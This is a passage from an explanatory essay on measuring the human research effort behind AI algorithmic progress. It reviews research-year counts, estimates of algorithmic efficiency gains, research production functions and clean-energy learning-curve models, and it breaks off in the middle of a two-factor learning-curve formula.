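# Measuring the human research effort behind AI algorithmic progress

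## What a quality-adjusted research year is and what it is compared with

A quality-adjusted research year (QARY) is a unit of human research effort equal to one year of research work, scaled up or down according to how good the work is. It is proposed as a way to help measure how much good research work goes into a given gain in artificial intelligence (AI) algorithms. If more capable people working on algorithms bring about more progress, then hiring plans and research budgets are useful for forecasting the field's future, but they are much less useful if progress comes mostly from faster computers.

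Luke Muehlhauser and Jonah Sinick used the unit, which they called "researcher years", in *How Big is the Field of Artificial Intelligence?* (2014), a blog post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the safety of advanced AI. They thought funding, QARYs and computing power were more relevant inputs to a forecast than calendar years, which some forecasters use to project the field's past rate of achievement forward. A calendar year counts the same whether a hundred people work in it or ten thousand. If a field doubles in size every ten years, it does as much work in the latest decade as in its entire earlier history. Provided that progress follows effort, a forecaster who averages over fifty calendar years of such a field will expect too little from the next ten.

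Forecasting from inputs requires knowing how many dollars, QARYs and computing cycles produced the progress so far. Muehlhauser and Sinick gathered counts of papers, journals, prizes and grants, which put AI at roughly a tenth of computer science, but they did not estimate those totals. They conceded that such counts capture the quantity of research better than its quality. In a footnote they added another input, the theory that AI imports from other fields such as statistics. A count of AI researchers would leave out the people who produced that theory.

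In *Modeling Progress in AI*, Miles Brundage (2015) suggested QARYs as a possible measure of the effort people put into inventing AI algorithms. He distinguished this from the work of adjusting a system to a particular task, and considered a result more impressive the less of that help the system needed. He argued that a model of AI progress should include some assessment of the scale and quality of the effort to invent algorithms, and pointed to clean-energy research, where modellers had used funding to approximate effort. He proposed comparing such measures with historical rates of AI progress to work out what drives it. He expected the data to come from bibliometrics (the statistical study of publications) and funding trends.

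Neither text gives a formula for quality, so it is unclear whether a year of work by the inventor of a major technique should count as two ordinary years or two hundred, or whether quality belongs to the person, the paper or the institution. The QARY's proponents had not yet measured it in 2014 and 2015. Later researchers have tried explicit weights.

### Measuring the gain in algorithms

The comparison requires a figure for progress as well as one for effort. Katja Grace produced an early estimate of progress in 2013 by examining several domains of computing. According to Brundage, she found that better algorithms had contributed about 50–100% as much to performance as better hardware.

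Most recent work uses a narrower measure, the training compute required to reach a fixed level of performance. Training compute is the number of floating-point arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Algorithmic efficiency, written A, is the inverse of the compute required. If a new method reaches the same performance with half the compute, A doubles.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, give a simple case. GPT-2 is a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, and its loss is a score for how badly it predicts the next piece of a text, so that lower is better. Between 2019 and 2026 the training needed to reach GPT-2's loss fell by a factor of 700. Spread evenly over seven years, that is

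700^(1/7) = e^(ln 700 / 7) ≈ e^0.94 ≈ 2.5

or a gain of about 2.5x a year, with the requirement halving roughly every nine months. The factor of 700 refers to training time, which stands in for compute only as long as the hardware stays the same.

Better algorithms account for only part of such a fall. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a February 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, compares GPT-2, which cost about $43,000 to train, with nanochat, a small language model that matches it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks and costs about $73 to train. The post roughly splits this 600-fold fall into 6x from cheaper hardware, 5x from better learning algorithms, 2.5x from engineering fitted to particular machines, and 8x from better training data. Its writer claims no expertise and presents the split as a plausible story, so the individual factors deserve little weight. If they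 are roughly right, though, learning algorithms in the strict sense improved by only about 1.26x a year.

### Why the estimates differ

In image recognition, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown found in 2020 that the compute needed to match AlexNet, the leading image classifier of 2012, had fallen 44-fold by 2019, or about 1.7x a year. The best-known figure for language models is higher. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) collected more than 200 evaluations of models from 2012 to 2023. They began with a scaling law, an equation that predicts a model's loss from its number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) and the amount of text it learns from. They then let the same number of parameters and amount of text count for more in newer models, and estimated the yearly increase from the data. They estimated that the compute needed for a given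 performance halved about every eight months (95% confidence interval roughly 5 to 14 months), which is a gain of 2^(12/8) ≈ 2.8, or about 3x a year.

The method assumes that every laboratory has equally good algorithms and data at any given date. Anson Ho, one of the lead authors, has since called that assumption clearly false in *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), an essay for the research institute Epoch AI. He cites Parker Whitfill's argument that the true growth rate might be up to nine times slower. A recalculation on updated data left the central figure at 3x a year but widened the 95% interval to between 1.5x and 64x.

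Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, took a different route and arrived at about 6x a year. Benchmarks, the standard tests on which developers compare models, soon become too easy to show any difference between the best models. The team therefore combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, into a single scale of capability. They supposed that capability C rises with the logarithm of training compute F:

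C = k · ln F + b

Here k is the benefit of extra compute, and b reflects the quality of the algorithms and data. To find k, the team compared models within each of three families of Meta's LLaMA models, because models in the same family share a training recipe but differ in training compute. The average k was 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, which is equivalent to multiplying compute by e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6 each year.

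The weak point is k, which the team had to estimate from four models per family. The LLaMA 2 family alone implies progress of about 4x a year and the LLaMA 3.1 family alone about 20x. With statistical error, the range is 1x to 50x. A low k makes compute look unhelpful, so more of the observed improvement counts as algorithmic progress. Ho, Denain and their co-authors were suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 result but had no strong reason to drop it. In the essay for Epoch AI, Ho's own best guess is higher again, at 10x a year with an 80% interval from 2x to 50x, though he describes the evidence as "pretty shoddy". That guess includes post-training, the later stages of training that turn a raw text predictor into an assistant or a reasoning model.

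These calculations also assume that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of compute in small and large training runs. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They trained small language models, removed or replaced one component at a time, and measured how much compute each version took to reach the same loss. Most components made less than a twofold difference, and the gains did not multiply. Changes whose separate effects implied a total gain of 21.7x delivered 7.9x when combined.

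The Transformer, the 2017 network design on which nearly all later language models rest, was the exception. Gundlach and colleagues compared it with the LSTM, an older design that processes text step by step. The Transformer needed about 8x less compute to reach an easy loss target and 29x less to reach a harder one, so its advantage grew with scale. The shift from "Kaplan" to "Chinchilla" scaling, a 2022 correction to how developers divide compute between a bigger model and more text, also yields larger gains in larger runs. The team extrapolated both effects to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the training compute that the trend among notable AI models implies for 2023. They attributed 352x to the Transformer, 3.7x to the correction and 2.6x to everything else they counted, for a total of about 3,360x since 2012, or 2.1x a year. On a logarithmic scale, the two scale-dependent changes make up 88% of the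 gain.

At small scale the total is far lower, at about 76x over the same eleven years, or 1.5x a year. That total combines the measured gains with published estimates for improvements that the team did not test. Cunningham and colleagues cite the work as giving a range from 1.5x a year at small scale to 2.5x at the frontier, but the frontier figure in the paper's latest version is 2.1x. The growth rate also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts models, which are Transformers that use only part of the network for each piece of text. The series becomes about 63% more efficient each year when compared with an LSTM, but it stays at twice the efficiency of an ordinary Transformer, so its growth rate against that baseline is zero.

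This complicates comparing QARYs with progress. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* describes a thought experiment in which developers adopt the Transformer in 2018 and afterwards change only the amount of compute. Measured efficiency would keep rising for years. Someone naively comparing the two would credit the rise to the researchers employed in each of those years, although the discovery was complete before they started and the later gains came from money spent on chips.

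The 88% figure should be treated with caution. The largest models in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and Ho points out in his essay that the extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude of compute. Nobody has tuned LSTMs at scale as carefully as Transformers, so a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap. The total is also lower, by a factor of 6.5, than the 22,000x that Gundlach and colleagues take from the 2024 study. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers may have found algorithms suited to large scale because compute was growing, and might have looked for different ones if it had not grown. The experiments are good evidence that efficiency gains can depend on scale, but they do not establish how much researchers would have achieved without more compute.

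Better training data is the other leading explanation. Beren Millidge argued in 2025 that most algorithmic progress is data progress, and Ho sets out the case in the essay for Epoch AI. Developers have moved from raw web pages to filtered and often machine-written text aimed at the tasks they care about, and they pay heavily for it. Surge AI, a supplier of training data, had revenue of over $1 billion. Distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger "teacher" model, can also save a great deal of compute. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities for 3% of the teacher's training compute. Part of that saving comes from how analysts count compute, since they usually leave the compute used to train the teacher out of the small model's total.

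Ho is not sure that better data can explain enough of the measured progress. Some studies tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data and still found very fast progress. But better data more easily explains the year before his essay, when capabilities improved without much growth in training compute. If the data explanation is even partly right, a QARY count should include the people who write, select and check training data, many of whom publish no papers and hold no research post.

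### From research effort to progress

To connect effort with progress, economists use a research production function, an equation that relates the rate of new discoveries to research effort and to what researchers already know. Cunningham and colleagues start from a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. In its common form it reads

dA/dt = L^λ · A^(1−β)

The left side is how fast algorithmic efficiency improves. L is the research labour at work at that moment, and A is the efficiency already reached. If someone could count QARYs, L would be the number of QARYs supplied per year.

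The exponent λ determines how much the rate of discovery rises when more people work at the same time. Some of their work is duplicated, as when two teams unknowingly test the same idea, so economists usually expect λ to be below 1. With λ = 0.5, doubling the labour multiplies the rate of discovery by 2^0.5, or about 1.4.

The exponent β governs how past discoveries affect the next ones. Dividing both sides by A gives the proportional growth rate of efficiency, g_A:

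g_A = L^λ · A^(−β)

If β is 0, a constant research staff would keep efficiency growing at a constant percentage rate forever. If β is above 0, ideas get harder to find, and the same staff produces smaller percentage gains as A rises. At β = 0.5, a fourfold rise in A halves the growth rate. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found in 2020 that β is well above 0 in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, where steady growth has required more and more research effort.

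A short derivation leads from this equation to something measurable. Take logarithms of both sides:

ln g_A = λ ln L − β ln A

Differentiate with respect to time, writing g_L for the growth rate of labour:

d(ln g_A)/dt = λ g_L − β g_A

Under steady growth g_A does not change, so the left side is zero. Then λ g_L = β g_A, and therefore

g_A / g_L = λ / β

This ratio equals the return to research effort under steady growth, and approximately equals it when the pace of algorithmic progress is roughly constant. At a return of 1, efficiency grows as fast as effort.

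The missing definition of quality matters less because the result depends only on growth rates. If the average researcher is worth 0.7 of some ideal standard every year, the 0.7 cancels and effort grows exactly as fast as headcount. Quality affects the result only when the average changes. For example, if headcount doubles each year while average quality falls by 10%, effort grows by 1.8x a year instead of 2x.

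Uncertainty about algorithmic progress does not cancel out of the estimated return. In a hypothetical field whose research labour doubles every year (g_L = ln 2), efficiency growth of 1.5x a year implies a return of about 0.6, growth of 3x implies about 1.6, and growth of 6x implies about 2.6. Even perfect knowledge of the human input would not show which of the three is right. The return also does not determine λ and β separately, because it is only their ratio. A return of 1 could mean that both equal 1, in which case doubling the staff overnight would double the pace of discovery, or that both equal 0.5, in which case it would raise the pace by about 40%.

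Algorithmic progress also depends on inputs other than labour. Brundage had already remarked that faster hardware speeds up the search for algorithms by letting researchers run more experiments in a given time. In their empirical work, Cunningham and colleagues replace L with a broader measure of research effort that combines human researchers, AI systems that do research, and experimental compute (the computing used to test ideas). When compute and AI help grow alongside the staff, dividing g_A by the growth of labour alone attributes the contributions of compute and AI to the staff.

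L is effort per year, but the literature also uses accumulated effort, the sum over all years to date. Muehlhauser and Sinick wanted to know how many QARYs had gone into the progress so far, which is an accumulated total. Ho's essay also uses accumulated effort, defining the return as r if doubling the total multiplies efficiency by 2^r. As long as effort grows at a steady exponential rate, the choice doesn't matter, because the total then grows at the same rate as yearly effort, and r equals λ/β.

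The two measures diverge when hiring stops. With L fixed, the production function implies that A^β increases by the same amount every year, so A, starting from a low level, grows in proportion to accumulated effort raised to the power 1/β. If λ and β are both 0.5, each doubling of accumulated effort multiplies efficiency by four when staff size is constant, but only by two in a steadily growing field. A given number of QARYs raises efficiency more when fewer people supply it over a longer time, because they duplicate less of one another's work.

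## The 2014 count of the AI research field

Muehlhauser and Sinick collected figures they could look up, and called the result a "quick and dirty" basis for later work. They wanted to use the figures for forecasting and to find out whether a few funders or research groups accounted for most of the field. If so, anyone hoping to influence the field could start with them.

Muehlhauser and Sinick took most of their figures from Microsoft Academic Search, a free search engine for scholarly papers that sorted its records by subject. It had one heading for AI and separate headings for natural language and speech, for machine learning and pattern recognition, and for computer vision. They therefore calculated most shares twice, with and without these three related headings.

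| What they counted | Computer science | AI heading alone | AI and the three related headings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publications, 2005–2010 | 100% | about 10% | about 20% |
| Journals | 1,360 | 106 (8%) | 172 (13%) |
| Conferences | 3,519 | 361 (10%) | 561 (16%) |
| Authors | 1.6 million | 0.26 million (16%) | 39% |
| Organisations | 11,338 | 7,125 (63%) | 21,802 (192%) |

The 2014 count put AI research at roughly 10% of computer science research. Membership of professional societies gave a similar figure. The Computational Intelligence Society of the IEEE, an engineering association, had about 7,000 members, 8% as many as the 85,000 in the IEEE's Computer Society. Google Scholar gave higher figures. A search for "artificial intelligence" returned about 30% as many results as one for "computer science" for 2011 to 2013, and 65% as many with no date limit. But a paper can contain either phrase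 without belonging to that field.

The organisation counts don't fit any of this. Muehlhauser and Sinick called them a puzzle, and suggested that the two communities had different norms or that the search engine counted organisations inconsistently. There is probably a simpler explanation. If one paper is enough to put a university on the AI list, a university with a single AI paper counts as much as one with a thousand, and most universities that do computer science will have at least one. Adding up the counts for four headings can also count the same university four times, which is how a "share" can reach 192%. Author counts have the same problem to a lesser degree, because someone who writes one AI paper and nine on databases counts as a full author under both headings.

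### The funding estimate

In 2011 the US National Science Foundation (NSF) had $636 million for computer science research. Of this, $169 million went to its Information and Intelligent Systems division, which matches the $168.74 million in NSF's spending plan (NSF, 2011). Only one of the division's three programmes, Robust Intelligence, was mainly about AI. Muehlhauser and Sinick did not have that programme's budget, so they assumed the three programmes received equal shares. This gives Robust Intelligence $56 million, or 9% of the $636 million.

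The agreement with the 10% figure is therefore weak evidence. The AI share would have been 13% if Robust Intelligence had received half of the division's money, and 4% if it had received a sixth. The estimate also leaves out military funders, companies and every country other than the United States. The Future of Life Institute's *Where We're At*, an undated set of slides, nevertheless lists the $56 million as approximate NSF funding for AI, without mentioning the one-third split. The slides do add that most funding comes from private companies and is hard to tally.

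### Why they used ratios

Muehlhauser and Sinick knew that their sources were incomplete, and in a footnote they explained why they still trusted the comparison with computer science. Let Q be the true quantity, E the estimate of it from some source, and F the factor by which the estimate is off, so that E = F · Q. Then

E_AI / E_CS = (Q_AI / Q_CS) · (F_AI / F_CS)

If a database holds 60% of AI papers and 60% of all computer science papers, both counts are 40% too low, but their ratio is correct. If it holds 60% of AI papers but only 50% of all computer science papers, the ratio is 20% too high, which is a smaller error than in either count.

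This works only when the AI and computer science counts are incomplete to the same degree. If they include 90% of AI papers and 60% of computer science papers, the ratio is 50% too high, although the AI count alone is only 10% too low. Classification errors do not cancel at all, because they change only the numerator. A computer vision paper belongs to computer science whether or not it is classed as AI, so including the related headings doubles the publication share from 10% to 20%.

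Duplicate author profiles may have distorted the 16% author share. Microsoft Academic Search created profiles automatically, and *The silent fading of an academic search engine* (Orduña-Malea, Martín-Martín and colleagues, 2014) found 14 for one man, the historian of science Derek de Solla Price. Duplicates were more common in languages where names have many variants or transliterations, such as Chinese and Russian. They therefore cancel out of the share only if AI had about the same mix of names as the rest of computer science.

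Converting the 10% ratio into a number of people also requires a count of computer science researchers. Muehlhauser and Sinick cited the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, which counted 26,700 computer and information science researchers in the United States. A tenth of that is about 2,700 people, which is about a hundredth of the author count of 260,000. The smaller figure covers people who held a certain kind of job in one country at one time, while the author count covers anyone in the world with an AI paper in the database, including people who had long since left research. Neither figure is a count of research years.

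### Growth rates

The growth series matter more than the 10% for estimating the return to research effort. Muehlhauser and Sinick said they had not studied the growth in AI researchers closely enough to estimate it, but they offered several substitutes. These cover periods of different lengths, so they are easier to compare as annual rates. A rise of 50% in five years is about 8% a year (1.5^(1/5) ≈ 1.08). A rise of 530% in fifteen years, which multiplies the starting figure by 6.3, is about 13% a year (6.3^(1/15) ≈ 1.13).

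The last column below gives the return that each series would imply if algorithmic efficiency improved by 1.5x a year.

| Series | Period | Reported growth | Per year | Implied return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI publications | 1965–1995 | at least 100% every 5 years | at least 15% | at most 2.9 |
| AI publications | 1995–2010 | about 50% every 5 years | 8% | 5.0 |
| NSF budget for Information and Intelligent Systems | 1996–2011 | 530% in total | 13% | 3.3 |
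| Researchers in OECD countries, all fields | 1995–2005 | 3.3% a year | 3.3% | 12.5 |

The last three rows cover roughly the same years, yet the highest return is nearly four times the lowest. A different pace of algorithmic progress would change all the returns in proportion, so this ratio would stay the same.

None of the series is a good measure of effort. The OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) counts researchers in every science, which Muehlhauser and Sinick themselves called a very weak proxy. If the number of AI researchers grew faster than the number of researchers in all sciences, the 3.3% growth rate is too low and the return of 12.5 is too high. The NSF budget paid for three programmes, only one of which was AI. It grew by 60% in 2003 and by about 10% a year in the other years.

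Publication counts at least cover the right field, but they measure researchers' output, so they can rise without any growth in the workforce if each researcher writes more papers. Part of the rise also comes from better coverage in the database. Orduña-Malea, Ayllón and colleagues (2014), in *Empirical Evidences in Citation-Based Search Engines*, counted the database's records across all subjects and found 1.27 million for 2000 and 2.35 million for 2010. That is growth of about 6% a year from more science and better coverage combined, only a little slower than AI's 8%.

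The same count shows that such a series can be badly misleading. Microsoft had stopped updating the service without announcing it, and the number of records fell to 1.39 million for 2011 and 8,147 for 2013. Muehlhauser and Sinick ended their series in 2010, so it excluded most of this drop. If they had continued it to 2013, AI research would have appeared to have almost stopped the year before they wrote.

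They also warned that a headcount should be read alongside signs of falling productivity, such as fewer patents per researcher and longer training. Output per researcher can fall because researcher quality has declined, but also because the remaining ideas are harder to find, which the exponent β in the production function already covers. Reducing the QARY count because ideas are harder to find would understate research effort, and therefore how much harder discovery has become.

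### Why there was no QARY figure

To calculate QARYs, Muehlhauser and Sinick would have needed the number of people working on AI each year, the share of their time spent on it, and a weight for the quality of their work. They had a list of everyone who had published but no data on working time, and their only evidence on quality was the share of prizes.

They credited AI research with six of the 46 Turing Awards (13%), the best-known prize in computing. Their own list has seven awards (15%) and nine winners, though they count eight winners in the text. Leaving out Robin Milner, whom they list for machine-assisted proof, gives six awards and eight winners, so perhaps they were undecided about him. The Nevanlinna Prize, for mathematical work in computer science, had gone to AI once in eight awards, in 1986.

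Since AI had about 10% of the papers and slightly more than 10% of the prizes, they suggested that research quality might be similar in AI and computer science. There are so few awards that one more or one fewer changes the Turing share by two percentage points. The inference also depends on how the field is defined. If the related headings are included, AI has 20% of the papers, and a prize share of 13–15% would make its research look worse than average. Prizes also go to a few outstanding people, often many years after the work, so they are weak evidence of the average researcher's quality in a given year. Even if the two fields were equally good, we would know the quality of AI research only relative to computer science, for which nobody had a QARY figure either.

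Citations would have covered many more researchers, but Muehlhauser and Sinick did not use them and warned that journals manipulate them. In one case they quoted, the *Journal of Banking and Finance* had an impact factor (the average number of recent citations per article) of 2.731, or 0.748 excluding its citations to itself.

### Field-wide counts today

OpenAlex, an open catalogue of more than 245 million publications, has replaced Microsoft Academic Search as the usual source for such work. The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, used it to count AI papers within computer science. The count rose from about 102,000 in 2013 to 258,000 in 2024, or 9% a year. AI's share of computer science papers was 40.9%, four times the share in the 2014 count. Much of that difference may come from the method, because the new count relies on software that assigns topics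 from a list of 15,000 based on titles and abstracts.

Other series in the same report grew much faster. Patent offices granted 3,866 AI patents in 2010 and 131,121 in 2024, a rise of 29% a year. The number of AI projects on GitHub rose from 1,549 in 2011 to about 5.6 million in 2025, or 80% a year, though fewer than 4% of them had even ten "stars" from other users. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated algorithmic progress in language models at 3x a year over much the same period. Given that rate, the implied return to research effort is about 13 using papers, 4.4 using patents and 1.9 using GitHub projects. The data are much better than they were in 2014, but the estimated return varies sevenfold depending on which series is used.

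The closest thing to a headcount is the data company Zeki's list of AI authors and inventors, which includes 220,520 people in the United States. The list leaves out China. Its most common specialities include healthcare and software engineering, so many of the people on it presumably apply AI rather than invent algorithms.

Paper counts are also a poor guide to where the leading systems come from. Stanford HAI attributes 68% of the 2024 papers to academia and 11% to industry, but companies alone produced 87 of the 95 notable models of 2025. Industry accounted for 19 of the 100 most-cited papers in 2022 and six in 2024. If a company does more research but publishes less of it, the paper count falls even though research effort has risen.

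The topic labels do not isolate work on algorithms either. The most common label, machine learning, appears on about 196,000 of the 258,000 papers, or 76%. The report's figure of 37% is a share of all labels, and each paper has about two. A paper that proposes a better way to train neural networks can have the same label as one that uses an existing network to spot diseased crops. Stanford HAI separately counts AI-related papers in the natural sciences, about 80,150 in 2025 and 26% more than the year before. These are mostly applications, but subtracting them from the computer science total would not leave only algorithm research, because they come from a different database and the computer science papers also include plenty of applied work.

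The OECD's AI observatory uses a stricter definition and takes some account of quality. According to its *OpenAlex Methodological note*, a paper on computer vision or language counts as AI only if it also has an AI or machine learning tag. The observatory then divides a paper's citations by its age in years and rates scores of 0.828 or below as low quality, scores up to 0.946 as medium, and anything higher as high. The middle band is so narrow that no five-year-old paper can fall into it, since four citations give a score of 0.8 and five give 1.0. A five-year-old paper with five citations therefore gets the same "high quality" rating as one with fifty thousand. The observatory also sorts papers by policy area, such as health or agriculture, but this again separates uses of AI from one another without separating out algorithm research.

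CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, came closer to the comparison Brundage had proposed. Its researchers counted the papers in three narrow subfields and compared the counts with benchmark results in each, to see whether sharp increases in publishing came with better performance. The subfields were speaker recognition, image synthesis, and re-identification, which means recognising the same person or object in different images. Unlike a field-wide count, this method matches effort to progress on the same problem. But it still measures effort by the number of papers, and benchmark results can improve because of more computing power as well as better algorithms.

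## Research funding in clean-energy models

Funding seems to measure research effort more directly than papers or patents do, because it is an input to research. The energy study that Brundage cited as an example is *Determinants of the Pace of Global Innovation in Energy Technologies* by Bettencourt, Trancik and Kaur (2013). Its main finding is that funding alone could not explain the rise in energy patents after 2000, which makes it harder to justify using public research funding as a proxy for effort.

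Earlier work found that total research spending and energy patents in the United States were correlated between 1970 and 2003, and blamed the weak patenting of the 1980s and 1990s on low investment. Bettencourt and colleagues searched patent offices around the world by keyword and collected about 73,000 energy patents from 1970 to 2009. Between 2004 and 2009, patenting grew by 13% a year in solar power and 19% a year in wind, although public research funding had risen only modestly. Nuclear fission, by contrast, received generous public funding for decades but produced few patents.

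### Funding, production and patents

The team's explanation was that companies also invest in a technology when its market grows. Few companies publish their research spending, so the team used production to represent private effort. Their model is

P = P₀ · R^a · C^b

P is the cumulative number of patents, R is cumulative public research funding, C is cumulative production (such as all the solar panels made so far), and P₀ is a constant. The exponents a and b are elasticities, so a 1% rise in cumulative funding raises cumulative patents by about a%, and a 1% rise in cumulative production raises them by about b%.

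For solar power, the best fit has a = 0.22 and b = 0.41. Doubling cumulative funding while production stays the same therefore raises cumulative patents by 16% (2^0.22 ≈ 1.16), and doubling cumulative production while funding stays the same raises them by 33% (2^0.41 ≈ 1.33). The two effects multiply, so doubling both raises patents by 55% (2^(0.22 + 0.41) ≈ 1.55).

| Technology | a (funding) | b (production) | Patents if funding doubles | Patents if production doubles | Patents if both double |
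|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar, worldwide | 0.22 | 0.41 | +16% | +33% | +55% |
| Wind, worldwide | 0.51 | 0.30 | +42% | +23% | +75% |
| Coal, United States | 0.18 | 0.43 | +13% | +35% | +53% |

In all three technologies, doubling both inputs produces less than twice as many patents. Funding matters more than production only in wind.

The model without production underestimated the recent rise in patents for all three technologies, and its curve bent in the opposite direction from the data. For example, after a government has spent the same amount every year for thirty years, its cumulative spending grows by only about 3% a year, and that rate keeps falling. With an exponent of 0.22, this adds about 0.7% a year to cumulative patents. Production that doubles every three years adds almost 10% a year with an exponent of 0.41. A larger exponent on funding could match the average growth in patents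 over the whole period, but it could not make patenting speed up while the growth of cumulative funding slowed down.

Recorded private research spending in the United States, for which figures were available up to 2003, did not account for the large growth in patents either. Public funding and production together predicted patents better than total recorded research spending did, so production may capture private work that companies do not report as research. But it could also capture other things, such as lessons learned in factories or a stronger incentive to patent when the market to protect is larger, so b is not a clean estimate of the return to private research.

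Bettencourt and colleagues report that the model accounts for more than 98% of the variation in cumulative patents for each technology. A fit this close is limited evidence for the model, because cumulative totals can only rise, and two series that both rise smoothly will usually fit each other well. They also fitted a version of the model in growth rates, which is a harder test, and reported that this supported their result.

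Two timing results make a causal interpretation less secure. Funding best predicted patent applications filed in the same year or the year after, which is a short delay for research. For wind, the best predictor was production three to four years after the patents. The team suggested that this might reflect the advance planning of large wind installations, but it is also consistent with new inventions leading to more turbines. The funding data, which come from the International Energy Agency (IEA), also exclude China for lack of data, although China was by then recording more energy patents each year than the European Patent Office. If Chinese research funding was growing quickly, some of its effect may appear in the model as an effect of production.

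More patents also don't necessarily mean better technology. The team found that citations per patent had held steady or grown slightly, so there was no sign that companies were simply filing more trivial patents, though the newest patents had had little time to collect citations. But the exponents only describe how patent counts vary with funding, not how much cheaper solar power became. The equivalent for AI would be a model that predicts the number of papers from research budgets. Researchers would still have to measure how much each additional paper improves algorithmic efficiency.

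### Progress driven by time or by effort

Other researchers have measured technological performance directly, usually by cost. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) collected data on the inflation-adjusted unit costs and production of 62 technologies, from transistors to beer, over periods of 10 to 39 years. They used these data to compare six proposed laws of how costs fall.

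The best-known models are Moore's law and Wright's law. Moore's law, familiar from computer chips, holds in its general form that the cost of a technology falls by a constant percentage each year, regardless of how much anyone makes or spends. Wright's law, from a 1936 study of aircraft manufacturing, holds that cost falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles. Cumulative production serves as a proxy for effort, on the theory that people learn by making things and do not forget what they learned.

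To compare the laws, Nagy and colleagues used hindcasting, which means forecasting years that have already passed. They chose a year in the data, fitted each law using only earlier figures, and compared its forecasts with what happened next. They repeated this for every technology and every possible starting year.

| Law | What cost depends on | Forecasting performance |
|---|---|---|
| Wright | cumulative production | best overall |
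| Wright with a lag | cumulative production a year earlier | similar to Wright |
| Moore | time | slightly worse than Wright, mainly over long periods |
| Goddard | annual production | worse over short periods |
| Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen | annual and cumulative production | worse over long periods |
| Nordhaus | time and cumulative production | large and inconsistent errors |

The Nordhaus law, which contains both Wright's and Moore's laws, fitted past data well but forecast so badly that the team dropped it from the final comparison. The differences among the other five laws were small. Errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between laws.

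It is surprising that Wright's and Moore's laws perform almost equally well, because they have opposite implications for policy. If Wright is right, a government can make solar power cheaper by buying more panels. If Moore is right, it only has to wait. The economist Devendra Sahal had explained in 1979 why data might fail to distinguish between them. Suppose that unit cost u falls exponentially with time t, as in Moore's law:

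u = u₀ · e^(−mt)

Suppose also that cumulative production grows exponentially:

C = C₀ · e^(gt)

The second equation can be solved for time, which gives t = ln(C/C₀) / g. Putting this into the first equation gives

u = u₀ · (C/C₀)^(−m/g)

This is Wright's law, with an exponent of m/g. Nothing in the derivation assumes that production affects cost.

For example, suppose the cost of a panel falls by 10% a year and cumulative production doubles every three years. After three years the cost is 0.9³ ≈ 0.73 of what it was, so an analyst can report that each doubling of production cuts the cost by 27%. The figure describes the past correctly even if costs would have fallen just as fast with no growth in production.

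Nagy and colleagues found that production had grown roughly exponentially in almost all of their datasets. Their direct estimates of Wright's exponent agreed closely with m/g.

Sahal's result also applies to AI research. If algorithmic efficiency grows exponentially at rate g_A and research effort at rate g_E, then efficiency is proportional to effort raised to the power g_A/g_E. This ratio is the formula for the return to research effort under steady growth, but it can be calculated from any two such trends, even unrelated ones. Interpreting it as a return requires assuming that effort causes the progress, and the steady trends themselves provide no evidence for this.

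If effort is only part of the cause, the calculated return is too high. Nordhaus (2014), in *The Perils of the Learning Model for Modeling Endogenous Technological Change*, argued that there is a basic statistical problem in separating learning from progress that would have happened anyway. Nordhaus showed that estimates of the learning effect will generally be too large, and that they change when the analyst specifies the model differently. A simplified calculation shows the direction of the error. Let costs fall at rate h because of outside progress and at rate w · g because of learning, where w is the true learning exponent. Then

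m/g = (h + w · g) / g = w + h/g

An analyst who attributes the entire fall to production obtains w + h/g instead of w. In the solar example, if half of the fall came from outside progress, the true effect of doubling production would be about 15%, not 27%. For AI algorithms, the outside progress could include faster hardware or ideas from statistics.

### What could separate them

To separate the effect of time from the effect of effort, researchers need cases in which effort did not grow at a steady rate. Suppose the doubling time for solar production suddenly drops from three years to two. Under Wright's law, the cost now falls by 27% every two years, or about 15% a year, while under Moore's law it continues to fall by 10% a year. Nagy and colleagues had too few such cases in their database. They suspected that Moore's law would do worse over longer periods, since other work had found that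 information technology improves at an increasing rate over the decades.

Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2022), in *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?*, used American military production during the Second World War to study how production affects costs. In peacetime it is hard to tell whether higher production lowers costs or lower costs attract more buyers. Wartime demand depended largely on the war rather than on prices, which reduces this problem. Production also did not simply track the passage of time, because it rose and then fell, as INET Oxford, an economics research institute, noted when announcing the work. Lafond and colleagues concluded that production experience and outside technological progress had contributed about equally to the fall in costs.

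This half-and-half split concerns factories making military goods, so there is little reason to expect it in AI research. The method is more useful because AI has the same problem of two-way causation. Progress attracts investors and students, whose money and work may then bring more progress. A test would need research effort to change for a reason unrelated to progress, such as a government cutting a research programme to balance its budget. Researchers could also compare subfields in which effort grew at different rates, provided the hardware available to each improved at a similar pace.

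### Research spending as a second factor

Wright's law leaves no role for research budgets, although governments spend heavily on energy research. Some energy economists therefore use a two-factor learning curve, in which cost depends on both cumulative capacity ("learning by doing") and accumulated research ("learning by searching"). Klaassen, Miketa and colleagues (2003), in *Public R&D and Innovation*, estimated one for wind farms in Denmark, Germany and the United Kingdom:

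u = u₁ · N^(−p) · S^(−q)

Here u is the cost of building a kilowatt of capacity, N is the total capacity installed so far, and S is a knowledge stock built up from public research spending. The constant u₁ can differ between countries. The knowledge stock in year t is

S_t = (1 − δ) · S_(t−1) + r_(t−x)

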